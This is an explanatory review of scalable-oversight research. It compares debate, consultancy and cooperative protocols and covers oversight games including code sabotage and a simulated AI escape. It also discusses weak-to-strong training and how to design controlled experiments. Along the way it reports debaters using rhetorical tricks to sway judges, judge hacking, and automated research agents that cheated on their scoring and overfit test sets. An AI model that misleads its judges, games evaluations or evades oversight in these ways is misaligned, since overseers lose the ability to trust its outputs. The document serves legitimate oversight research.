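Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They strengthened some of them by having another model pick the most persuasive of several drafts, and others by having a model criticise a draft and then revising it. The debaters met in a tournament on 291 questions, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. An Elo rating, a measure devised for chess, gives each player a number so that the difference between two numbers predicts who will win. A player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability

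1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

which is 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for a lead of 400.

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Researchers can compute the rating without an answer key, so a developer could track it on questions that nobody can check and hope that accuracy rises with it.

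Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters did better with the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. When two copies of a model debate, the judge's expected accuracy depends only on this advantage. The judge should be right 76% of the time if the advantage is 200 points and half the time if it is zero, however skilled the debaters are.

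An earlier experiment on the same set of reading questions found no such trend. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained a version of Claude 2 to win debates. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The reward for an argument was the strength of the judge's preference for that side, so one side gained what the other lost. Radhakrishnan also strengthened the debaters by choosing the best of up to 16 drafts. Both methods raised the debaters' ratings, and their effects added up, but higher ratings had no strong effect on the judge's accuracy.

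The judge did improve, because Radhakrishnan trained it too, on questions with known answers. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 training steps and to 77.7% after 50. Another model trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the judge had learned to use the arguments better.

The two studies probably differ because they strengthened their debaters in different ways. Base model was the best predictor of a debater's rating in the tournament. GPT-4 Turbo quoted the stories more reliably and invented fewer quotations than the weaker models, so the strongest debaters gave the judge better evidence. Radhakrishnan's debaters were all the same model at different stages of a short training run, and training may have improved their presentation more than their reading. In a discussion of *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*,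 Radhakrishnan said that the debater had picked up stylistic tricks before the judge was also being trained. For example, it opened its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might seem correct at first glance. A trick like this raises a debater's rating without giving the judge any information.

This explanation is incomplete, because Khan and colleagues also found that the judge's accuracy rose when they strengthened a single model by choosing among more drafts, one of the methods Radhakrishnan used. The studies also differed in the number of rounds, the judge and whether the debaters could reply to each other, and neither study varied all of these separately. Radhakrishnan thought the lack of a trend probably reflected the limited ability of models at the time.

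Later results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judge accuracy rose modestly with stronger debaters on hidden-text tasks and hardly at all on visible ones. Researchers at NYU found almost the same upward trend when the judge read two consultants' arguments side by side, so the trend, even if real, may not depend on debate.

### What persuasiveness means without an opponent

Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose in debate but fell in assigned consultancy as the models arguing became more persuasive, even with the same kind of questions and the same judge. They suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

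Part of the drop is simple arithmetic. A consultant's persuasiveness in this study is its win rate, the share of sessions in which the judge sides with it. This resembles the expected agent score, which measures approval rather than honesty. Since the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a win rate W of one half or more limits how accurate the judge can be:

judge accuracy ≤ 1.5 − W.

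If a consultant wins 80% of its sessions, the judge can be at most 70% accurate. Accuracy must therefore eventually fall as the win rate approaches 100%, however the consultant behaves. Khan and colleagues accounted for this by adding a point at 50% accuracy and a 100% win rate when they fitted their trend line.

When the consultant's win rate W is below one half, the ceiling on judge accuracy is W + 0.5, so it rises as the consultant becomes more persuasive. The consultants that Arnesen and colleagues trained went from winning 36% of the time to about half, and judge accuracy did not clearly change. So the two studies may have observed different parts of the same relationship.

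Debate has no such ceiling. When two copies of a model debate, one always wins, so their average win rate is one half no matter how persuasive they are. Researchers therefore rate debaters against other debaters. A debater's rating and a consultant's win rate are different quantities, so a rise in one cannot be compared point by point with a fall in the other.

Even a single standard test of persuasiveness might not solve the problem. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared several such tests and found that a high score on one did not guarantee a high score on another, especially when one measured rational persuasion and the other manipulation. Scores for rational persuasion largely followed general ability. An experimenter could therefore see a different trend after ordering the same agents by a different test.

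### General ability and skill at oversight

Engels and colleagues avoided this difficulty by putting general ability on the horizontal axis for every protocol. They used 14 models, the best of which was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, and took each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, as a measure of its general ability. The models then played four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat oversight. Every model got one rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H, so that

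P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They assumed that skill in a game depends on general ability g in a simple way. Below some level g₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to matter. Above a higher level g₂, the player has mastered the game and cannot improve. In between, skill rises in a straight line:

- E(g) = E₁ for g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) for g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₂ for g ≥ g₂

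The slope α is how many points of game skill a player gains per point of general ability. Engels and colleagues tested the model on a counting game with a known perfect strategy. The weakest AI models were all about equally bad, stronger ones improved steadily, and skill stopped rising once they found the perfect strategy.

In the table, code inspection means searching for sabotaged code, and the wargame simulates an escape by an AI system. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

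| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Code inspection | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

These differences matter because two protocols can perform equally well on today's models and diverge on stronger ones. Suppose the overseer wins half the time in each of three games, and both sides then gain 400 points of general ability. In the first game, only the overseer's skill rises, by one point for each point of general ability, and its win rate becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−1)), or 91%. In the second, only the opponent's skill rises at that rate, and the overseer's win rate becomes 1 / (1 + 10), or 9%. In the third, both rise at that rate, and the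 overseer's win rate stays at 50%.

However, the slopes alone aren't enough to predict the outcome. In both debate and the wargame, the overseer improves with stronger models while the opponent stays flat, but debate has the highest estimated success and the wargame the lowest. The wargame's opponents start with a large advantage, which the overseer can't overcome at a gap of 400 points. A trend from one protocol can predict the outcome of another only if both the starting level and the slope carry over.

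The flat line for debaters also means something different from the one in the wargame. In debate, the "opponent" is a pair of agents, one of which defends the truth. As debaters get stronger, the judge hears better arguments on both sides, and Engels and colleagues expected these to cancel out. In the wargame, the opponent faces no rival agent working for the overseer. Engels and colleagues suggest that its skill is flat because models of all strengths used similar strategies.

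If the trend that Khan and colleagues found held here, the debaters' line would slope downwards, because stronger debaters would make the judge's task easier. Engels and colleagues found a flat line even on the same set of reading questions, but they used only 20 questions per task, which is too few to rule out a modest slope.

There is some evidence that a persuader's ability matters little outside debate too. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) had models try to change each other's answers and found that weaker models were easier to persuade, but that using a more capable persuader made little difference. The questions were simple, though, so a stronger persuader may have had little more to offer.

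The upward trend for opponents in code inspection may also flatten. A saboteur in this game has to change a program without breaking it or letting the overseer notice. Stronger models more often produced a working program, but their working changes were no harder to spot. Once nearly every attempt works, further ability may bring no advantage in this game. Extending the trend in a straight line past that point would make code inspection look worse than it is.

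### How the 400-point estimates depend on the lines

The estimates for models 400 points apart are extrapolations, because the models that Engels and colleagues tested had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points. The estimates depend on the straight lines continuing outside that range without reaching the upper plateau. In the example where the overseer's skill rises one for one, a plateau after the first 100 points would leave the win rate at 64% instead of 91%.

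The estimates also cover oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each stage. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best result.

Whether splitting oversight into stages helps depends on how often the overseer beats an opponent of its own general ability. Suppose both sides' skill at the game rises one for one with general ability, and the overseer wins 91% of games against its equals. It then wins 50% against an opponent 400 points stronger. If an intermediate stage is added at 200 points, each stage succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. But if the overseer wins only half its games against its equals, a single stage succeeds 9%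 of the time and two stages only 6%. Adding a stage therefore helps in the first game and hurts in the second, even though skill rises with general ability at the same rate in both.

A judge who guesses between two options is right half the time, so the estimate for debate approaches 50% as the gap widens, while the estimates for the other protocols can approach zero. Debate's lead at this gap comes mostly from its question having only two options.

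The debate results also show how much the task, which differed from game to game, can matter. The judge's skill rose with general ability on questions about common misconceptions, logic and reading, but both lines were mostly flat on a set of yes-or-no questions. If a trend can disappear when only the questions change, the different trends in debate and code inspection can't be attributed to the protocols alone. Testing whether the protocols cause the difference would require models to play every game on the same questions.

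The opponents were also only instructed to be adversarial. Engels and colleagues could not train them because many of the models were proprietary. The slopes therefore describe agents that were not trained to be adversarial, and such training can make an agent much better at exploiting a particular judge.

### Stronger judges

Developers can also ask what happens when the judge improves. They can replace a model judge with a better one each year, but a human judge will stay the same while the agents improve.

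Trends with stronger models also differ between protocols. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, better judge models made debate more useful but hardly improved consultancy. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, debate closed about 60% of the gap between a judge who knew nothing about the story and one who could read it. Consultancy closed a smaller share of the gap as the judge improved. Taking a majority vote among several verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy by about 4 points in debate and slightly lowered it in consultancy. In consultancy, the judge hears only one side of the argument, and a more capable judge or more votes don't supply the other side.

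*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* found that a cooperative protocol did better than debate with a weak judge but worse with stronger ones. In the cooperative protocol, two agents who disagree look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents, this protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average when the judge was the weakest of three. With the two stronger judges, debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

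A plausible explanation for the reversal is that the judge's ability matters more in debate than in cooperation. The cooperating agents reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Accuracy under this protocol therefore depends almost entirely on the agents, and a better judge adds little. In a debate, the agents never agree, so the judge has to decide, and accuracy improves with a better judge. Debate becomes more accurate than cooperation once the judge is good enough to gain more from the argument than from accepting the agents' conclusion.

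The mechanism also suggests that, with the same judge, the cooperative protocol would improve as the agents became more knowledgeable, as long as they were sincere. The experiment assumes that they are, and a judge who accepts nearly every agreed answer offers little protection if they aren't. This resembles OpenTrust. Rising accuracy under such a protocol would show that the agents know more, but it would be little evidence of how well anyone could oversee them.

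These figures come from three judges, and the gaps for the two stronger ones differ in the wrong direction for a smooth trend. Other studies also give reasons not to expect such a trend. Carro and colleagues compared judges with very different abilities, people and the small model Gemma-3-4B. Both were far behind the debaters, but debate helped people and made Gemma much less accurate. Elasky and colleagues found that the gap in problem-solving ability between agent and judge did not predict where a critic would help. Plotting accuracy against the size of the ability gap may therefore leave out what determines the result, such as whether the judge checks the agents' claims.

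### From small models to a production model

The most direct way to test a trend is to take a method that works on small models and try it on a large one. Anthropic did this in 2026 with weak-to-strong training, which does not involve debate.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to do such training. Each copy could run experiments, share findings with the others and submit results for scoring. The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, and the weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion. The score was the performance gap recovered, where 1 means the strong model does as well as it would after training on correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four known methods. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about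 $18,000.

The task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. On new tasks, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code.

Anthropic then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a gain of half a point. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on the production system.

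The method corrects the weak teacher's mistakes. It asks the untrained strong model which response is better, in several wordings and with the responses in both orders, and uses the pattern of disagreements to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It then trains the strong model on the corrected labels and repeats the process twice. This requires the strong model to have fairly clear preferences before training, but on the production data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

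Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They asked only for a single-letter answer, and letting the model reason first might have produced a stronger signal. They tried only one method, and the data and training system changed along with the model's size, so we can't conclude that scale caused the failure. Still, a near-perfect score on small models did not guarantee any gain on a large one.

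The small-model scores may also have been somewhat too high. The agents could submit unlimited answers, so they could tune their methods to the test set. Some also cheated, for instance by running the code the model was supposed to assess, and the researchers disqualified the cheating they found. They conclude that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

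Results on small models can also understate how well a method would work on stronger ones. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on worked examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. A developer who discards every method that fails on small models may discard some that would have worked on the models that matter.

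## What a controlled comparison has to hold fixed

When Anthropic moved a training method from small models to a production model, the method's gain disappeared. The data and the training system had changed along with the model's size, so nobody could tell which change was responsible. Comparisons between oversight protocols have the same problem. Debate and consultancy have different rules, but in most experiments they also differ in how many words the judge reads, how often the models run, how much care went into the prompts, and total cost. Any of these differences can change the judge's score.

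An experimenter can equalise only some of these factors, because others define the protocol. A practical test is whether a developer could change the factor and still be using the same protocol. Word limits can be equalised, since a consultancy with twice the word limit is still a consultancy, but the number of agents can't be, because a debate needs an opponent.

### Questions, answers and models

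Every protocol should face the same questions, with the same share of wrong answers. Suppose judges in one protocol approve 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, while those in a stricter protocol approve 80% and 10%. If half the answers are wrong, the stricter protocol is more accurate, 85% to 77.5%. If only a tenth are wrong, the lenient one is more accurate, 91.5% to 81%. They tie when a third are wrong. Fixing the share makes the comparison fair only at that share, so it is better to report the two approval rates separately, so that readers can calculate the accuracy for the mix they expect.

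If an experimenter drops failed runs, the protocols can end up being compared on different questions, because runs with long transcripts may time out more often than runs with short ones. Elasky and colleagues compared protocols only on the questions completed under every protocol.

The comparison also has to hold fixed the answers being judged. If the agent writes a new answer for each protocol, one judge may get an easier batch than another. Elasky and colleagues generated each answer once and reused it in debate, consultancy and the shorter versions of both, so any difference in scores came from the rest of the transcript. Answers can't be held fixed across training, because training is meant to change them. After training, an experimenter can still test every judge on one fixed set of answers and separately measure how good each trained agent's own answers have become.

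The agent and judge models should also be the same for every protocol, as should the settings that determine how much computation they use, such as how long they may reason and how many votes the judge casts. But even a well-controlled comparison that uses a single pair of models may hold only for that pair. A critic helped in three of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tried, so an experimenter who tested only one pair could have found either that a critic helps or that it doesn't.

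### What the judge sees and how much it reads

The judge needs the same access to the source text and the same tools under every protocol. For example, software that marks which quotations are genuine has to do so for both the consultancy judge and the debate judge. The agents will still tell the judge different things under different protocols. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that it is not obvious how to adjust for the different amounts of information or intelligence that protocols deliver to the judge. For most purposes an experimenter should not try, because a protocol is meant to deliver information.

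If each agent writes 150 words in each of two rounds, a consultancy judge reads 300 words and a debate judge reads 600. This difference can affect the judgement, because some model judges favour length and people get tired. The experimenter can equalise the totals by cutting the debaters to 75 words per speech or giving the consultant 300, but a debater with 75 words may have no room to explain a subtle error, and a consultant with 300 has more room to mislead. It therefore makes sense to run the comparison at two or three total lengths and see whether the ranking of the protocols changes.

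Human judges also need the same time limit under each protocol. Without one, they are likely to spend longer on a debate because it gives them more to read, and part of the gain may come from thinking about the question for longer.

### Model calls and roles

Debate has two agents and consultancy has one, so a comparison can't match them on both calls per question and calls per agent. Suppose each debater speaks twice, for four calls per question. If the consultant speaks four times, the calls per question are equal, but the consultant speaks twice as often as each debater. If the consultant speaks twice, the calls per agent are equal, but debate uses twice as many calls per question.

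Double consultancy matches both counts, since two consultants speak twice each. Elasky and colleagues used it to control for the amount of computing, and adding the second consultant did not close the gap with debate. But the judge in that control ruled on both consultants' answers, so much of the extra computing gave the judge a second answer to assess instead of more help with the first. A closer match would be one consultant who writes two drafts of every speech and submits the better one. This would use as many calls per question as debate, and the judge would read no more than in an ordinary consultancy.

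Role assignment should be the same in both protocols being compared. Comparing a debate where models are assigned sides with a consultancy where the model chooses its own mixes the effect of having an opponent with the effect of letting a usually correct model choose what to argue. Some protocols have no sides to assign. For those, an experimenter can have the agent argue once for the true answer and once for the false one, and this is the method behind the agent score difference.

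### Prompts, training steps and the metric

Researchers tend to put more effort into the prompts for the protocol they are studying than into those for its baseline. Suppose someone tries ten prompts for debate and one for consultancy on 100 questions, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each score is 4.6 points, and the best of ten independent scores will be about 7 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller, but still present, if all ten prompts are tested on the same questions, because a hard question is hard under each of them. Researchers can correct for this by trying the same number of prompts for each protocol, choosing among them on one set of questions, and reporting the score on another.

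Training two models for the same number of steps does not ensure that they get the same amount of training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate in 2026, they used a quarter of the learning rate they used for the lone solver, to keep the two players stable, and half of each batch trained the critic. In the version with a rebuttal, only about a third of each batch trained the solver's first response. After the same number of steps, the debating solver had therefore practised on fewer solutions, and each update had changed it less.

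Training debate with a lower learning rate and half the batch size can distort its comparison with a lone solver in both directions. Slower learning delays debate's improvement, so a short run would make debate look worse than it is. It may also delay judge hacking, in which case some of debate's stability late in training comes from slow learning and would disappear in a longer run. Training a lone solver with the same settings would separate the effect of slow learning from the effect of the critic. If that solver also kept its accuracy for the whole run, less of debate's stability would be due to the critic. Plotting the judge's performance against the solver's improvement, instead of the number of steps, would also help.

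The metric is the easiest factor to hold fixed, provided the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results. Publishing the judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers lets others compute whichever metric they prefer.

### Equal budgets and curves of budgets

Since the calls can't all match, an experimenter can instead give each protocol the same total budget and divide it in the way that suits that protocol. In debate, part of the budget goes to an opponent. In consultancy, that part might go to more drafts or more votes from the judge. The budget should be measured in whatever is scarce, which means dollars if the judge is a model and minutes of attention if the judge is a person.

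Holding the budget equal can change which alternative is a fair comparison. Elasky and colleagues paid about $58 for full debates on their programming problems and about $21 for single critiques, which worked just as well. A full debate cost nearly as much as three critiques, so the fair comparison is with a judge who reads two or three of them. Kenton and colleagues cite a similar result from work in which models debate to improve their own reasoning, where debate did no better than a majority vote among the same number of model responses.

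Comparing protocols at a single budget may still mislead, because their ranking can change as spending rises. Suppose consultancy scores 70% with two calls per question and 71% with eight, while debate scores 66% with two and 78% with eight. A test at only one of these budgets would show a clear winner but miss the reversal. Running each protocol at several budgets and plotting the scores as a curve shows the reversal and where more spending stops helping. The curve for single critiques and full debates is flat between $21 and $58.

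### Seven protocols in one framework

Few studies compare several protocols while holding most of these factors fixed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) does this for seven protocols, including debate, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does it for debate, its own cooperative protocol and double consultancy. The table covers the main experiment in each.

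| Factor | Hammond and Adam-Day | *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Same programs, half of them faulty | Same questions, on which exactly one of two agents was right |
| Models | Same agent and judge models | Same pairs of agents, same judges |
| Agents per question | One or two | Two |
| Rounds | Differ by protocol | At most five, but the cooperative protocol stops at agreement |
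| Length of a message | At most 150 words | At most 150 words in debate, a few reasoning steps in the cooperative protocol |
| Training | Same method, eight rounds | None |
| Prompts | Differ by protocol | Differ by protocol, including the judge's |

Hammond and Adam-Day base their framework on interactive proofs, a part of complexity theory in which a limited verifier questions a powerful prover that it cannot trust. The verifier corresponds to the judge and the prover to the agent. Hammond and Adam-Day describe every protocol as a game with a set of players, the channels through which they can talk, an order of turns, and a reward for each player. These four elements make up the protocol, which gives experimenters a principled reason to hold everything else fixed.

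Irving and colleagues placed debate at PSPACE and a lone consultant only at NP, but a lone consultant also reaches PSPACE if the judge can ask it unpredictable questions over many rounds. Debate's theoretical lead over a lone consultant therefore depends on the judge being unable to do this. Two consultants that cannot confer reach an even larger class, because the judge can cross-examine them.

For the main experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming questions, each with one correct human solution, and had a model insert a subtle bug into a copy of a correct one. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o mini the verifier, both now outdated. In each training round, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the exchanges that had earned them a reward.

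Every protocol modestly beat a verifier trained alone. The best results, about 11 points ahead, came from a single prover that the verifier could question and from two provers that could not confer. But a verifier that gets a single message reads at most 150 words, while one that asks several questions reads several times as many. The comparison is fair if the number of turns is part of the protocol, but it can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the extra words.

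Debate's result also depended on the training method. The verifier learned only from exchanges in which it had been right. It started out reluctant to approve any program, so most of these exchanges ended in rejection, and training made it more reluctant. The problem was worst in debate and when the verifier worked alone. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true answer in a share of the exchanges, starting at 80% and falling to zero. Debate then did much better on a worst-case measure, the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Average accuracy rose slightly under some protocols and fell under others.

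Hammond and Adam-Day suspect that code is a hard subject for debate, because the agent arguing for rejection only has to point to one bug while its opponent has to defend every line. A different protocol had an even larger advantage on their other task, in which small neural networks had to decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) had the same structure. Only the protocol in which the verifier questions a single prover helped much, and its verifier became nearly perfect. The verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. A verifier that can't send messages can't do this, and the strategy is harder to learn with two provers. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the gap mainly to the task.

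### 62.1% against 49.2%

In the disagreement paper's main result, judges were right 62.1% of the time with the cooperative protocol and 49.2% with debate, averaged over 12 combinations of question set, agent pair and judge. The models debated 620 expert-level questions on which two agents had given different answers, one of which was right.

On average, the debates gave the judges no useful information, and in seven of the 12 conditions the judges were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. The paper's theory assumes that even the weakest judge picks the right one of two answers half the time, so something in the debates lowered the judges' accuracy. The judges may have been easy to mislead, or they may sometimes have chosen an answer that neither debater had defended.

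Debate is a weak baseline here, since double consultancy averaged 57.0% and beat it in eight conditions. The cooperative protocol beat double consultancy in nine conditions, but by only 5.1 points on average, and it trailed with one of the two agent pairs.

A judge who always sided with the stronger agent in each pair would have beaten all the protocols, because that agent had the right answer on 64.6% of the questions. This rule would have outscored the cooperative protocol by 2.5 points. The researchers checked whether the imbalance explained their result by sampling questions so that each agent was right about half the time. The cooperative protocol still beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions, with an average score of about 59%, compared with 42% for debate. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain its lead over debate on these questions, and the agents' discussion does better than chance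 at finding the right answer.

The cause of the lead is less clear. The experimenters could not equalise the agents' freedom to change their minds and stop when they agree, because that is part of the cooperative protocol. But they could have equalised what the judges read. The debate judge read the whole transcript, while the cooperative judge's prompt set out each agent's final answer and reasoning and stated whether the two agreed. Debate judges could be shown final positions in the same layout. A second missing control is to use the agents' agreed answer without a judge, which matters because the judge almost always accepted that answer.

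In one condition, six of 72 debates and one of 72 cooperative discussions failed to finish. The researchers computed accuracy on the completed cases only, and debate scored 24.5 points lower. Even if the judge had been right on all six missing debates, debate's accuracy would have risen only from about 42% to 47%, so the failures don't explain the gap.

The cooperative protocol's lead over debate, 12.9 points on average, also differed greatly between the agent pairs. It was 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but 21.3 points with two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

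### Failure to carry over as an interaction

Statisticians use the word interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Write A(p, c) for the judge's accuracy under protocol p in condition c. Debate's lead over consultancy in that condition is A(debate, c) − A(consultancy, c). The interaction between protocol and condition is the difference between the leads in two conditions:

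I = [A(debate, c₁) − A(consultancy, c₁)] − [A(debate, c₂) − A(consultancy, c₂)].

If I is zero, the lead carries over from one condition to the other. In the disagreement paper, which compares the cooperation and debate protocols across two agent pairs (the conditions), I is 17.0 points. By a rough calculation, that is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

The same terms can be rearranged:

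I = [A(debate, c₁) − A(debate, c₂)] − [A(consultancy, c₁) − A(consultancy, c₂)].

Each bracket now holds the effect of changing the condition under one protocol. An interaction therefore means both that the ranking of the protocols fails to carry over between conditions and that a finding about one protocol fails to carry over to the other. When Elasky and colleagues gave their programming transcripts to a stronger judge, the judge's score rose by about 11 points in consultancy and by less than half a point in debate. Someone who had studied only debate would have concluded that the judge's strength hardly matters, which is wrong for consultancy.

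The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. A lead of 80% over 70% is 10 percentage points and a lead of 94% over 90% is only 4, but the two are almost the same in log-odds, since each multiplies the odds of a correct verdict by about 1.7. An experimenter should therefore name the scale in advance. If debate leads in one condition and trails in the other, the reversal appears on both scales.

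A small estimate of I does not prove that a result carries over, because a small experiment may miss a large interaction. Before claiming that the result carries over, the experimenter should decide how large a difference would matter, say five points, and check that the whole confidence interval for I lies within that margin. A protocol that the experiment leaves out has no value of A, so the experimenter cannot estimate its interactions from the other protocols.

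### A design with 24 cells

A factorial design runs every combination of the factors. The one sketched here has four.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Open consultancy; a single critique; proposer-critic debate with rebuttals |
| Gap | The judge cannot see the source text; the judge can see it |
| Judge | A small model; a larger one that is still weaker than the agents |
| Optimisation | Agents that only follow prompts; agents trained on that judge's verdicts |

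Crossing three protocols with three two-level factors gives 24 cells. In every cell, the judge rules on an agent's proposed answer, so one metric covers them all. In the 12 cells without training, the protocols can share the same frozen answers. The gap can vary while the questions stay the same, as in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which ran science questions with and without expert explanations. Engels and colleagues gave each type of oversight its own task, so their design couldn't separate the effect of the oversight from the effect of the task.

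Judges who see only the question and the proposed answer would serve as a baseline. This adds four conditions that are cheap to run, one for each combination of gap and judge. Human judges could replace the larger model, but they would cost much more.

The trained cells need 12 separate training runs, and asking more questions can't make up for having too few runs. If accuracy varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two protocols with one run each has a standard error of 2.8 points from that source alone. A true gap of five points would then often fail to reach significance, however many questions the experimenter asked. Three runs each would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points and bring the total to 36 runs. The Qwen experiment on debate training cost about $250 per 100-step run, so 36 runs of that size would cost about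 $9,000.

### How many questions

Suppose the true accuracies are 70% and 75%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none (significance) and an 80% chance of detecting one that exists (power). If each protocol gets its own questions, the number each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.05²,

or about 1,250. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

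Testing both protocols on the same questions takes fewer questions, because those on which both judges are right or both are wrong don't affect the difference. The number needed depends on how often the verdicts differ. It falls to about 780 if they differ on a quarter of questions, and to about 470 if they differ on 15%. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, the verdicts would differ on 40% of questions, and using the same questions would save nothing.

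An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it has about twice the variance and needs about twice as many questions per cell.

| Five-point effect to detect | Questions per cell, different questions | Questions per cell, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two protocols | 1,250 | 780 |
| Interaction between protocol and condition | 2,500 | 1,570 |

At 1,570 questions per cell, the design needs about 37,700 verdicts. An experimenter testing whether debate's lead depends on the judge can pool the cells for both gaps and both levels of optimisation, which could cut the number of questions per cell to between 400 and 1,570, depending on how strongly the results in those cells are correlated. Testing whether training changes how debate's lead depends on the judge would take about 3,100 questions per cell.

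Earlier studies were much smaller. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used 100 questions, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues used 128 for each task. If two protocols are tested on the same questions and their verdicts differ on a quarter of them, 100 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 14 points, and 128 can detect about 12. To be detected reliably, an interaction would have to be about 20 points with 100 questions and about 17 with 128. If the 2024 study pooled its three hidden-text tasks and, separately, its five visible-text tasks, the same rough calculation suggests it could detect a difference of about nine points between debate's leads in the two groups. Asking the judge about each question several times makes its verdicts less noisy, but it can't replace new questions.

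Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems, enough to detect effects of three to five points, but their 120 logic puzzles were too few to do so. On the puzzles, debate's gain of 14.0 points for one pair had a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 23, and its gain of 15.7 points for the other had an interval of about 6 to 26.

For the cells without training, finding suitable questions is a bigger obstacle than money. The questions have to be difficult enough that the agent is sometimes wrong, have reliable answers, and work both with and without a source text. Elasky and colleagues paid $58 for full debates on their 976 problems, and at that rate 12 cells of 1,570 questions would cost about $1,100.

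A design this large also produces false positives. Comparing three protocols in pairs under eight conditions takes 24 comparisons. If the protocols were all equally good, about one of the 24 would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The experimenter should name the one or two comparisons that matter before running the experiment.

### Equal settings or best settings

One objection is that holding everything fixed produces a comparison nobody will use. Without a word limit, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained wrote at length and won on almost every problem. With a limit, debate did better than training against the judge alone. If a fair comparison had required the critic to write as freely as the solver, debate would probably have looked like a poor method. No developer would use a protocol at settings that suit a different one. On this view, researchers should tune each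 protocol as well as they can and compare the best versions.

For a developer choosing a protocol today, the right comparison gives each protocol whichever of the two judge prompts suited it better. Under that comparison, the 14.0-point lead that Elasky and colleagues first found for debate falls to 7.3 points, and to 1.9 with the stronger judge.

A protocol's best settings are hard to define because they depend on how long someone has searched for them, and inventors usually spend longer tuning their own protocol than the alternatives. Tuning also requires known correct answers, which are missing in the cases scalable oversight is meant for. The two-point lead that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate compares each method at its peak, which they could find only because they had the answers. This comparison understates debate's practical advantage, because it stops the lone solver at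 a point that nobody could identify in real use. A tuned comparison can also overstate how well a protocol will work, as when the protocol depends on a carefully chosen word limit and is then used with a new judge whose weakness nobody has measured.

Knowing a protocol's best settings also does little to explain why it won. If the critic's word limit works because one judge favours long arguments, a developer using a different judge needs to know that, and only an experiment that changes the limit and nothing else will show it.

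Most of the conflict goes away if the experimenter treats tuning as part of the budget. The experimenter tunes each protocol freely within the same number of trial runs, using questions with known answers. The experimenter then fixes the settings and tests them on a different kind of question, with a judge that played no part in the tuning. For example, the tuning could use school mathematics and the test could use competition problems. The answers to the test questions are used only for scoring, so each protocol is tested on questions it could not be tuned on, as it would be in real use.
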